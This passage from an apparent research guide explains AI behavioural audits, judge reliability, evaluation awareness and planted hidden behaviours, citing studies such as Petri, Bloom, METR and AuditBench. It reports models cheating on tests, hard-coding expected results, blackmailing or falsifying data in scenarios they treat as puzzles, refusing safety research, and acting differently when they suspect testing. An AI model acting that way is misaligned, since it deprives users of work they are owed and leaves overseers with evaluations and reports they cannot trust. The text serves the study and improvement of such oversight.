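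In May 2026 Anthropic released Petri 3.0 and handed its development to Meridian Labs, the nonprofit behind Inspect Scout. Anthropic says it did this so that outsiders would see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists over 170 built-in seeds and 38 scoring dimensions, such as unprompted sycophancy. The judge scores each dimension from 1 to 10 and justifies the score by citing particular messages.

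One of Anthropic's first uses of Petri was a battery much like the invented one. Target models worked as agents inside fictional organisations, with routine tasks such as summarising documents, and evidence of wrongdoing lay deep in the files. Some models reported it to outsiders on their own initiative. Researchers read transcripts from Claude Sonnet 3.7, picked out four factors that might matter and varied them systematically on several models:

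- Models that acted autonomously, with a goal that conflicted with the wrongdoing, were much more likely to report it than models in an assistant's role, which usually told the user.
- Models were less likely to go outside the organisation when its leaders appeared uninvolved.
- Dramatic remarks in the files, such as a warning that the regulator must not find out, had a measurable effect on only two models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1.
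- When the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, models reported it less often, but some still did.

In one of the harmless versions, a company was dumping clean water into the ocean. The documents described this as safe but also contained messages about keeping it "under wraps". Anthropic takes the remaining reports as evidence that models were playing a part in what they took to be a story. That is plausible, but a model might also have distrusted a company that kept a safe practice secret. A version with clean water and no secrecy would test this.

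The study also shows how an auditor can change what an evaluation measures. Anthropic wanted to know whether models would decide on their own to report wrongdoing, but the auditor sometimes set them up as assistants and then asked leading questions, such as whether any authorities should know. A model that responded by contacting the authorities was following a suggestion, which nobody would notice from the scores alone.

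Investigators can now choose between control and realism. In standard Petri, the auditor writes the target's system prompt and tools, which suits a battery that varies one factor at a time. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that runs the target inside a real coding product, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, with that product's own prompt and tool definitions. The add-on is better for estimating what a deployed agent would do, but the investigator can change less.

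### Bloom

Petri covers many behaviours, while its companion, Bloom, measures one in depth. Gupta and colleagues divide Bloom's process into four stages. A model analyses the researcher's description of the behaviour, then generates scenarios that might elicit it. An auditor runs these scenarios with the target, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

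Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* documents the current version, which runs on Petri's auditor and target and can also produce variations of each scenario. One built-in variation changes trivial details, such as the user's name, and another adds emotional pressure. Researchers can also write their own, such as one in which the user claims to be an executive. Five scenarios with two variations each make 15 tests, counting the originals.

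This comes close to the matched design in the table, and the version with trivial changes serves as a placebo. But the auditor improvises its side of each conversation in response to the target, so two versions of a scenario will differ in more than the named factor. Repeated runs average out the random differences, but they don't help if the auditor always pushes harder when it plays an executive. For single-turn tests, the original Bloom can keep the prompts identical, which avoids the problem but rules out long agent runs.

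To test whether Bloom detects what it should, Gupta and colleagues used hidden system prompts to give models ten odd behaviours, such as growing steadily peppier during a conversation. They compared each altered model with the ordinary one over 50 conversations, without showing the hidden prompt to the auditor or the judge. Bloom's scores distinguished the two for nine of the behaviours. For the tenth, self-promotion, the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

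This is good evidence that the scores respond to the behaviour. It doesn't show that a rate from Bloom matches the rate in real use. The choice of auditor can also change the rate greatly. When GPT-5 ran the peppiness scenarios, the altered and ordinary models differed by about 1 point on the ten-point scale, compared with about 6 points for the other auditors. A low score may therefore mean that the auditor failed to bring the behaviour out. Meridian Labs advises researchers to cite Bloom results with their full configuration.

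### Behavioural audits in system cards

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, including its 2026 releases. The UK AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research.

The resulting scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that a score's absolute value depends on how many of the seeds could plausibly provoke the behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. Adding 100 seeds about cooking would lower every model's average for deception without making any model more honest.

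The number of scores can also give a false impression of precision. In the comparison published with version 2.0, each model received 1,086 scores on each dimension, because two auditors each ran the same 181 seeds once and three judges scored every transcript. Since the scores share transcripts and seeds, they carry far less information than scores from 1,086 separate conversations would. Some scores may also be missing, because the software records none when the judge model refuses to grade a transcript, according to Meridian Labs' version history. If judges refuse the worst transcripts most often, the average will look too good, so an audit should report how many scores are missing.

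Anthropic has also tested its pre-deployment audit on three models that were set up as saboteurs. The automated auditing agent's scores and written report were enough to expose only one of them. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the agent had scored highest for concerning behaviour. An investigator who has only the averages in a system card can't read the transcripts or tell whether a rise in deception, for example, came from one kind of scenario or from all of them.

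### Checking the judge

Some results can be scored without a judge model. In the leap-year battery, comparing the files before and after a run shows whether a test has changed. It is harder to decide automatically whether an agent had a good reason to disable a style check. If a judge model makes that decision, its output needs to be compared with human labels, just as a scanner's does.

Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models, using Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two judges rank the same items. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the true figure for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.92, so it may not be better than Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes,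 which probably raised both correlations. Opus 4.1 agreed with the human labels most consistently at the top and bottom of the scale. Agreement there matters more than agreement in the middle if the investigator only counts transcripts above a high threshold.

A judge should also score the same transcript consistently. In early experiments with Petri, two scores from the same judge for the same transcript typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude models almost never changed their scores on a second reading, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably. A consistent judge can still be inaccurate, since it can repeat the same mistake every time.

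A judge's bias towards particular models is more serious in a comparison. Anthropic had five models judge the same Petri transcripts. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, while its ratings of other developers' models were closer to theirs. This is only slight evidence of bias, and the simplest precaution is to use judges from several developers and leave out each judge's verdicts on models from its own developer. When investigating causes, I would also hide from the judge which version of a scenario it is grading, where possible. If the judge can see that the agent had an official source for the expected value, it may grade the same edit more severely.

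### Questionnaires from human psychology

In another kind of battery, which takes much less work, the model describes itself. Psychologists measure personality with questionnaires in which people rate how well statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious" describe them. The most common ones measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers have given these questionnaires to language models since at least 2022, hoping the scores would predict behaviour.

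Evidence is mixed on whether the scores are stable. *ActTraitBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which leading models often gave different results when given the same test again. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how well the answers in a questionnaire fit together, can also be misleading because models tend to agree with statements that contradict each other.

Contreras (2026) got very stable scores in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by asking about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. He put 240 statements to 25 models, 30 times each. The answers fell into five groups, including guardedness and verbosity, each with an alpha of at least 0.93. He then collected 2,500 responses from the same models to everyday prompts and had 151 people rate a sample for the same five traits.

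The models' descriptions of themselves had almost no correlation with these ratings (average 0.09, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as much more guarded.

Unreliable ratings would weaken any correlation, so Contreras estimated how much. The human ratings of guardedness had a reliability of 0.62, so even a perfect questionnaire could correlate with them at only about √0.62, or just under 0.8. The actual correlation was −0.14, far too low for noise in the ratings to explain. The highest correlation was for verbosity, at 0.40, but its interval included zero, and the self-reports hardly predicted how many words a model wrote.

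Contreras also had three judge models rate the responses. For responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against judge models would have concluded that it worked. The difference is barely statistically significant and the sample was only 25 models, so the result needs repeating, but it is a reason to have people rate the responses to at least part of any battery.

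Questions about a specific task can predict a model's behaviour better than general personality questionnaires. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. It compared Big Five questionnaires with questions about the task at hand, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the task-specific questions predicted risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty with an average correlation of 0.40, about as well as such questions predict people's behaviour. The correlation for the Big Five was no higher than 0.07 on any of these three tasks.

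On implicit bias, by contrast, the more strongly a model stated its intention to sort words without bias, the more stereotyped its responses were.

A model that answers the questions and then does the task in the same conversation can see its own answers and may act to stay consistent with them. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore also put the questions and the task in separate conversations. For most models, the relationship between answers and behaviour then weakened sharply. It disappeared for sycophancy, which depends heavily on the immediate prompt, but persisted more for implicit bias, where the models behaved almost identically across conversations. Giving the models detailed personas made their answers more consistent but did not make their behaviour match those answers.

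Contreras compared different models, while Kocielnik and colleagues compared one model under different settings, so their correlations measure different things. Both results are evidence against using a questionnaire to explain an incident. If the leap-year agent strongly disagrees with "I change tests to make them pass", the investigator has learned how it answers that statement, but still needs the 40 projects to find out whether it changes tests.

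### Wording, contamination and missed opportunities

Contreras also wrote short scenarios with four possible responses to test the same tendencies as his statements. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07, so neither ranking can be taken to show the models' true tendencies. Behavioural tests can be just as sensitive to wording. If the difference between two conditions of a battery is smaller than the difference between phrasings of the same condition, the investigator hasn't yet shown that the conditions have an effect.

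Ambiguous scenarios are also a problem, because an edit to a test is poor evidence of cheating if half the readers of the project think the test is out of date. The judge's verdict will then depend on which interpretation it uses. Before running any models, the investigator can ask a few programmers what a conscientious colleague would do in each project, then rewrite or drop any projects they disagree about.

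Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test. Bean and colleagues found that 38% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes contamination more likely. A behavioural test can be contaminated even if the model hasn't memorised an answer, because training on discussions of a famous scenario, such as the blackmail one, may have taught it which response researchers approve of. One check is to write new scenarios with the same structure but different details. If the model behaves well in the published scenario and badly in the new ones, the published score is no longer informative. Bloom can generate new scenarios for each evaluation, but then two evaluations don't use exactly the same test.

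A model can also appear well behaved because it never noticed the chance to misbehave. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote seeds to make them more realistic, since models that recognise a test may behave differently. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Judging from the transcripts, this was probably because the opportunities now came later and among more mundane material, and some models missed or ignored them. A battery should therefore record whether the target opened the relevant file or otherwise came across the opportunity, and report the rate of misbehaviour among runs where it did, as well as overall.

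### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, a decision about how to count certain runs changed the result of an evaluation more than 20-fold. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

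| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at a task, solves it honestly in 6, fails honestly in 4 and cheats in 10. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 60% if the cheating runs are left out. Each choice rests on an assumption about what the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that it would never have succeeded in them. Leaving them out assumes that it would have succeeded as often as in its honest runs, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Leaving out cheating runs also left METR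 with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

The automatic scores record only whether a submission passed, so they would not have revealed any of this. A person or a model had to examine what GPT-5.6 Sol did in each run and decide whether it had broken the rules, and any cheating they missed still counts as success in the 11.3-hour figure. The three figures also don't show why the model cheated. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. To measure that effect, METR would have to run matched versions of the same tasks, including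 some that state plainly which strategies are forbidden and some in which the exploit doesn't work.

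## Checking whether the model behaves differently because it is being tested

A developer who runs the leap-year battery wants to know how the agent will treat customers' projects. The results apply to those projects only if the agent behaves the same way when it is not being tested. Many models can recognise at least some tests. This recognition, called test awareness, may or may not change what a model does.

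### Noticing, inferring and reacting

Suppose the agent finds that the project folder is called "task_017" and has no history of earlier changes. It may notice that the setting looks artificial, and it may also infer that someone wants to see whether it will edit the test. It may then repair the function because of that inference, when it would otherwise have edited the test.

An agent's belief that it is being tested biases the result only if it changes the agent's behaviour. The bias is the difference between the edit rate in the test and on the same task in real use. If the agent would have repaired the function in either case, both rates are zero and so is the bias, even if the agent is sure the project is a test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that detecting an evaluation and acting on that detection can vary partly independently, so a measurement of one can't replace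 a measurement of the other.

Singh and colleagues say a model has "simulation awareness" when it notices that a setting is artificial, and "evaluation awareness" when it infers what is being measured and adjusts to it. They consider simulation awareness less of a problem, because a model that doesn't know what the test measures has no clear way to game it. That is reasonable for deliberate gaming, but a model may also behave worse because it thinks the setting is fictional and nobody can get hurt.

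### Recognition that never reaches the text

A model can recognise a test without writing that it has, because recognition doesn't require written steps. Bürger and colleagues found that a patient's sex could influence a diagnosis with almost no mention in the reasoning. A clue that the patient is fictional could influence the diagnosis in the same way.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained this behaviour into the open model Qwen3.5-27B. They trained it first on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated, and then on reasoning edited to remove mentions of evaluation. On a set of exam questions, the resulting model put the sign in 99.7% of its answers but mentioned in only 17% of its traces that it was facing a test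 question. This shows that recognising a test can affect a model's output while mostly staying out of its reasoning, but not that models do this without such training.

*Measuring non verbalised eval awareness* describes similar experiments on models that other researchers had trained to write code differently under evaluation. By default, when these models recognised a test, they nearly always mentioned it. When told to answer immediately, without reasoning, they often recognised the test but didn't mention it.

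### Counting spoken recognition

The usual check is to have a judge model flag every trace that mentions a possible test. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late checkpoint (a saved version of a model in training). *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about the same work, adds that some of their alignment training at least doubled test awareness. If misbehaviour falls after such training, part of the reason may be that models recognise more tests.

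Developers now report in their system cards how often models show awareness of being tested. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. Anthropic describes the rate for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, as significantly higher than in prior models. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic reports significant rates of test awareness that the model does not always put into words.

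How often a model says it recognises a test depends on the scenarios and on how the investigator counts. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic found that model said so more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos, although Anthropic's Petri audits found the opposite.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated work at an AI company, where the models helped with safety research and had opportunities to sabotage it. They used a modified version of Petri, whose auditor often rolled the conversation back and started a new branch when the model mentioned a test. Suppose a run has four branches and the model mentions a test in two of them, but not in the last. The run is a yes if a mention in any branch counts, a no if only the last branch counts, and 50% if the branches are averaged. Souly and colleagues used all three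 measures because the last branch alone would understate how often models recognised the test.

A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that the situation might be a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. These counts include passing remarks, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but this is weak evidence that it didn't suspect one, because the researchers couldn't read its reasoning and it wrote little else.

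A low count can also mislead when the reasoning is available. In UK AISI's tests, spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for the next model, Opus 4.6, which on its own might suggest that test awareness had almost disappeared. But when the testers asked afterwards whether the interaction had been an evaluation, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

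The higher figure, 45.5%, doesn't measure how often the model recognised the test during the run either, because the question itself suggests that the run might be a test. Investigators should ask the model the same question about transcripts from real use. If it also labels 40% of those as evaluations, the 45.5% is weak evidence that it can tell tests from real use.

### Comparing runs with and without it

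If recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, runs that mention a test might differ from runs that don't. Singh and colleagues compared these runs for the funding email, where Kimi K2.5 had to decide whether to tell investors about human rights abuses. The model mentioned a possible test in under 10% of runs, and its rates of disclosure, refusal and ordinary compliance were nearly identical whether or not it did so.

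They conclude that the model noticed an artificial setting but did not game the evaluation. The equal rates fit that conclusion, but one trace they quote describes "a test scenario about ethical decision-making in AI", so the model sometimes inferred what was being measured. The comparison may also be imprecise. If it used only the original condition, with roughly 108 runs, at most about ten runs mentioned a test, and a rate of 65% in ten runs has a margin of error of about 30 points.

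More runs would not fix the other weakness, which is that the comparison is correlational. The researchers didn't decide which runs would contain a mention, so the two groups may differ in other ways. In an invented example, the leap-year agent edits the test in 10% of runs with long reasoning and 50% of runs with short reasoning, whether or not it mentions being tested. Long reasoning has more room for such a mention:

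| | Runs that mention a test | Edits among them | Other runs | Edits among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning | 40 | 4 | 60 | 6 |
| Short reasoning | 10 | 5 | 90 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 9 (18%) | 150 | 51 (34%) |

Recognising the test seems to halve the rate of edits, but it has no effect at either length. A real effect can be hidden in the same way. The group without mentions may also include runs in which the model recognised the test without saying so, which would make any effect of recognition look smaller than it is.

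Results from other models vary. Bharadwaj summarises work by UK AISI and the research company Goodfire, which found that newer open models mention evaluation more often and that this inflates their measured safety. Researchers can better test whether these mentions affect behaviour by inserting or deleting them and letting the model continue. Donnelly and colleagues cite two studies that did this. One, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that the edits changed the rate of covert actions, while a 2026 study of open reasoning models by Knecht and colleagues found small effects at most. A small effect from an insertion is hard to interpret because models often ignore sentences that don't fit their reasoning.

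### Puzzles and role play

Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports cases where Gemini behaved worse when it thought it was being tested, whereas most worries about test awareness assume that it makes models behave better. The researchers ran Gemini on 40 workplace tasks with an incentive to act unethically, a version of the number-guessing game, and the blackmail scenario with some of its strongest nudges removed. A judge model read Gemini's raw thoughts, decided whether Gemini was clearly treating the situation as contrived, and recorded what Gemini thought the situation was.

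Overall, Gemini acted unethically almost as often in the runs with clear recognition as in the full set, but this average combines two opposite patterns. Gemini took fewer unethical actions when it described the scenario as a trap or a safety test, and more when it called it a puzzle or a simulation. In the blackmail scenario, for instance, it described the affair and the deadline as "a classic puzzle setup" with blackmail as the solution. In one workplace task, it identified an ethics test but falsified the data anyway and praised the puzzle as clever.

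Conclusions about the funding email need caution because recognising a test can affect behaviour in opposite directions, and an average can hide this. Suppose that in half of the runs where the model recognises the test, it treats the scenario as a trap and misbehaves 10% of the time. In the other half, it treats the scenario as a puzzle and misbehaves 70% of the time. The average is 40%. If the model also misbehaves in 40% of the remaining runs, recognition will seem to have no effect. Investigators should therefore group the runs by what the model took the situation to be.

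Google DeepMind acknowledges that its evidence is correlational too. A more direct test is to change the situation so that it no longer resembles a puzzle. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated in puzzle environments and that prompting rarely stopped it, but that nearly all the cheating disappeared when it played against a human. This fits the puzzle explanation, but the model may also have cheated less because a human opponent could lose unfairly or notice the cheating. The same post describes a pattern that Lindner and colleagues found, in which Gemini recognised that a scenario tested for a particular harmful action and then deliberately took that action.

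A low rate of misbehaviour in a test may underestimate or overestimate the rate in real use. A model that readily treats ethical problems as puzzles is still a concern, because real situations can also resemble puzzles.

### Making the scenario more realistic

Some clues that reveal a test are easy to remove. Dubois and colleagues describe a "benchmark" file path in AgentHarm that a text search of the tool outputs would have found. Investigators can also read the traces that mention a test and list the details the model cites.

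In the standard version of Petri, the auditor sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools or gave obviously fake outputs. To make their simulated laboratory more realistic, Souly and colleagues copied the tools and request patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, by inspecting the traffic it sends. To check the result, they summarised tasks from records of real Claude Code use at UK AISI and had the auditor simulate them. They then showed models a real transcript beside a simulated one and asked which came from an evaluation.

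The best model chose correctly 62% of the time, and most scored below the 50% expected by chance. A score far below 50% would also be a warning, because it would mean the model could tell the transcripts apart but labelled them the wrong way round. In a separate comparison, Sonnet 4.5 rated the new simulations as less like an evaluation than standard Petri 74% of the time.

The models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because these involved higher stakes than ordinary coding. Souly and colleagues call this task-driven awareness, as opposed to awareness driven by the environment. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that the plausibility of the task mattered more than the realism of the scenario. More realistic tool outputs can't remove this kind of clue. The clue distorts the test results less if the same task would also arouse suspicion in real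 use, because the model would then behave the same way in both.

Google DeepMind's researchers find it very hard to get models to do anything concerning without some drama in the scenario. Removing the drama to make a scenario more realistic may therefore also remove the model's reason to misbehave. If the misbehaviour then stops, that does not establish that the model misbehaved earlier because it believed the scenario was fictional.

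### Telling the model whether it is a test

Investigators can also state in the prompt that the scenario is or isn't a test and compare the results. Unlike a comparison of mentions, this is a counterfactual experiment. Donnelly and colleagues used their model's section sign to check what such statements do to recognition. The table gives the share of answers with the sign:

| Prompts | No statement | "Evaluation" | "Deployment" | "Not an evaluation" |
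|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Real user conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% |

Telling the model that it was in deployment made little difference on the exam questions, perhaps because a deployed model can also be tested. Telling it outright that this was not an evaluation was much more effective. But on simulated agent tasks, the sign appeared in fewer than 7% of runs, even when the model was told in the prompt that it was being evaluated. These tasks looked very different from the model's training examples, so the sign may not be a reliable indicator there of whether the model recognises an evaluation.

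An investigator could run the battery on the leap-year agent with no statement, with each of the two opposite statements, and with a placebo sentence. If the edit rate is 8% in all four conditions, test awareness probably has little effect, provided the agent accepts the statements. If the rate rises to 25% under "This is not a test", the agent may have been behaving well because it suspected a test. It may also have taken the sentence as permission to be careless, or found it suspicious because real users seldom say this. The traces can help distinguish between these explanations.

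### Comparing with real use

Records of real use avoid the problem of artificial scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, when the company monitored its internal use of the model, fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model) involved attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately.

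A misbehaviour rate measured across all completions in real use can't be compared directly with a rate from a battery, because a battery gives the model an opportunity to misbehave in every run. If only one completion in 1,000 offered such an opportunity, misbehaviour in 0.01% of all completions would mean misbehaviour in 10% of the opportunities. A fair comparison needs real tasks with the same temptation as the test, and a monitor that catches the behaviour equally well in both. Some behaviour is also too rare or too dangerous to wait for in real use.

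Even a few cases from real use can show that a behaviour isn't confined to tests. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in their simulated laboratory, but Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research there. Sonnet 4.5 also refused two real requests from the team while they were preparing the study, including one to format descriptions of the test scenarios. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they make it unlikely that the refusals were only a response to being tested.

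### Suppressing the internal representation

With access to a model's activations, researchers can try to remove recognition directly. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts, one of each pair addressed to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. They recorded the activations a for both and averaged the differences:

v = (1/16) × Σ (a_user − a_evaluator)

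The result, v, is a direction in the model's activations. Adding a multiple of v to the activations as the model writes should make its internal state more like its state in real use, and subtracting it should do the opposite. Researchers call this steering, and they rerun the test with it to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

In six open models, this direction separated evaluation prompts from real conversations better than chance, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But it barely predicted which prompts would make a model mention being tested, with correlations below 0.19. Still, subtracting the direction increased these mentions in three of the models tested, so it has some causal effect on what models write.

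Steering doesn't always stop a model from recognising a test. When Donnelly and colleagues steered their model towards deployment, the rate of the section sign in its answers fell from 5.0% to 0.2% on harmful requests, but only from 99.7% to 90.6% on the exam questions. If misbehaviour stays the same after steering, that may be because the model still recognises the test.

It is also difficult to check whether a model has stopped recognising that it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues tried three kinds of activation-reading tool to predict when signs of this recognition would appear. The best version of each had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, and all three were close to chance on one set. A low reading from such a tool is not proof that a model took a scenario as real.

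When Anthropic suppressed these representations in Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful system prompts, with limited effects elsewhere. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's two possible explanations. The model may cooperate with misuse more in real use than it does in tests. Or asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the suppression removes a safeguard that would also work in real use. Mowshowitz thinks this should not be hard to test. One test would be to apply the same suppression to real misuse attempts from the company's records and see whether cooperation rises there too.

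Strong steering can damage a model, and Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some settings. Steering in a random direction at the same strength is a useful control. According to Google DeepMind, steering is more informative when a model behaves perfectly in a test, because it may uncover hidden misbehaviour. If the model already misbehaves and calls the scenario a puzzle, better behaviour after steering is only weak evidence that it is trustworthy.

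### Reporting a result when recognition remains possible

The leap-year agent disabled no security checks in 300 unrelated runs, which put the upper bound on its rate of disabling them at about 1%. Suppose it mentioned a possible test in 36 of those runs and, when asked afterwards, classified 120 of them as tests.

Leaving out the 120 runs raises the bound to 3/180, or about 1.7%, but this assumes that the other 180 are typical of real use and that the agent recognised none of them as tests. The bound rises to about 41% under the most pessimistic assumption, which is that the agent would have disabled a check in every run it classified as a test if it had believed the situation was real. That is probably far too high, but the test results alone can't rule it out. Evidence from the other checks can justify a lower figure, and a report should state which assumption it uses.

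The report should also include how often the agent mentioned being tested without being asked, how often it recognised a test when asked, the share of runs with readable reasoning, and the results under each statement it was given about testing. A fair summary for this agent would be, "The agent disabled no security checks in 300 simulated runs. When asked, it classified 120 of those runs as tests. We do not know how it behaves when it believes the consequences are real." If the agent had disabled some checks, the report should include how often it had described those runs as a game or a simulation.

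Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being evaluated that the results would be unreliable. Declining was better than offering false reassurance, but publishing the main results from the transcripts with that caveat would have given readers more information, including whether the model misbehaved even when it knew it was being tested.

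## Measuring how often these methods find the true cause

An investigator of the leap-year case might conclude that the agent edited the test because it was instructed to make the test suite pass. Nobody can check that conclusion against the true cause of the behaviour, which is usually unknown. This makes it hard to tell whether a method of investigation works, or whether a new tool reveals anything that reading the transcript doesn't.

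Researchers test these methods in three ways. Some train a behaviour into a model on purpose and see whether an investigator finds it. Others use resampling to answer questions about reasoning traces, then see whether a method gives the same answers. Others run experiments first, then test whether an explanation helps to predict the results.

### Planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some defer to users who are wrong, and others give only positive feedback to people who work for Anthropic. In the behaviour closest to the leap-year case, the model hard-codes the expected test results when a programming problem is impossible, then presents the code as a complete solution.

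Each behaviour has four versions because the researchers used two methods to plant it and two to train the models not to disclose it. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the models then disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them again on conversations with the disclosures edited out. For half of the models they used KTO, which also penalises the original disclosures, and those models disclosed the behaviour least.

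The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model under investigation, set its system prompt and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent made ten guesses, and a judge model counted the attempt as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The agent made 16 attempts at each model with each tool, or 896 attempts per tool.

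| What the agent could use besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without help | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues plain text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply. User sampling worked well on the models that flatter Anthropic staff. They wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the models treated people from different companies. The agent then found the flattery in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two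 of the versions, but rarely through chat alone.

Tools that read or alter activations helped only on the easiest models, those trained on documents without KTO, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They lowered it by about 4 points on models with KTO training. No tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and then with KTO.

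An agent can also have the right evidence and fail to use it. In two thirds of the attempts that offered text completion without help, the agent never tried it. For the model that hard-codes test results, a tool that splits activations into labelled features picked out features for competitive programming problems, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Petri summaries helped agents find deference to users (41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 with chat alone), but they also led agents to pursue suspicions such as self-preservation and to question the model less.

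Allowing ten guesses is generous, since a developer with ten candidate explanations would still have to find out which one is right. The agent making the guesses also has a different task from the leap-year investigator. It has to discover what a model does, whereas the investigator already knows that the agent under investigation edited a test and wants to know what led to the edit.

### Marks left by the planting

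Planting a behaviour may make it unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models trained on narrow material, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and the model it was trained from on the opening tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, then averaged the differences between the two models' activations.

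These differences revealed what the training had been about, even though the text was unrelated to it. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When the researchers decoded its activation differences into words, the results included "cat" and "kitty". When they added the differences to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee". An agent with access to such results did more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models at identifying the general aim of the training, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

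Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting, in which the model learns whatever its training examples all share and applies it everywhere. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the effect, though sometimes the model then learned the planted behaviour less well. A tool that succeeds on planted behaviours may therefore be detecting marks that ordinary training would not leave.

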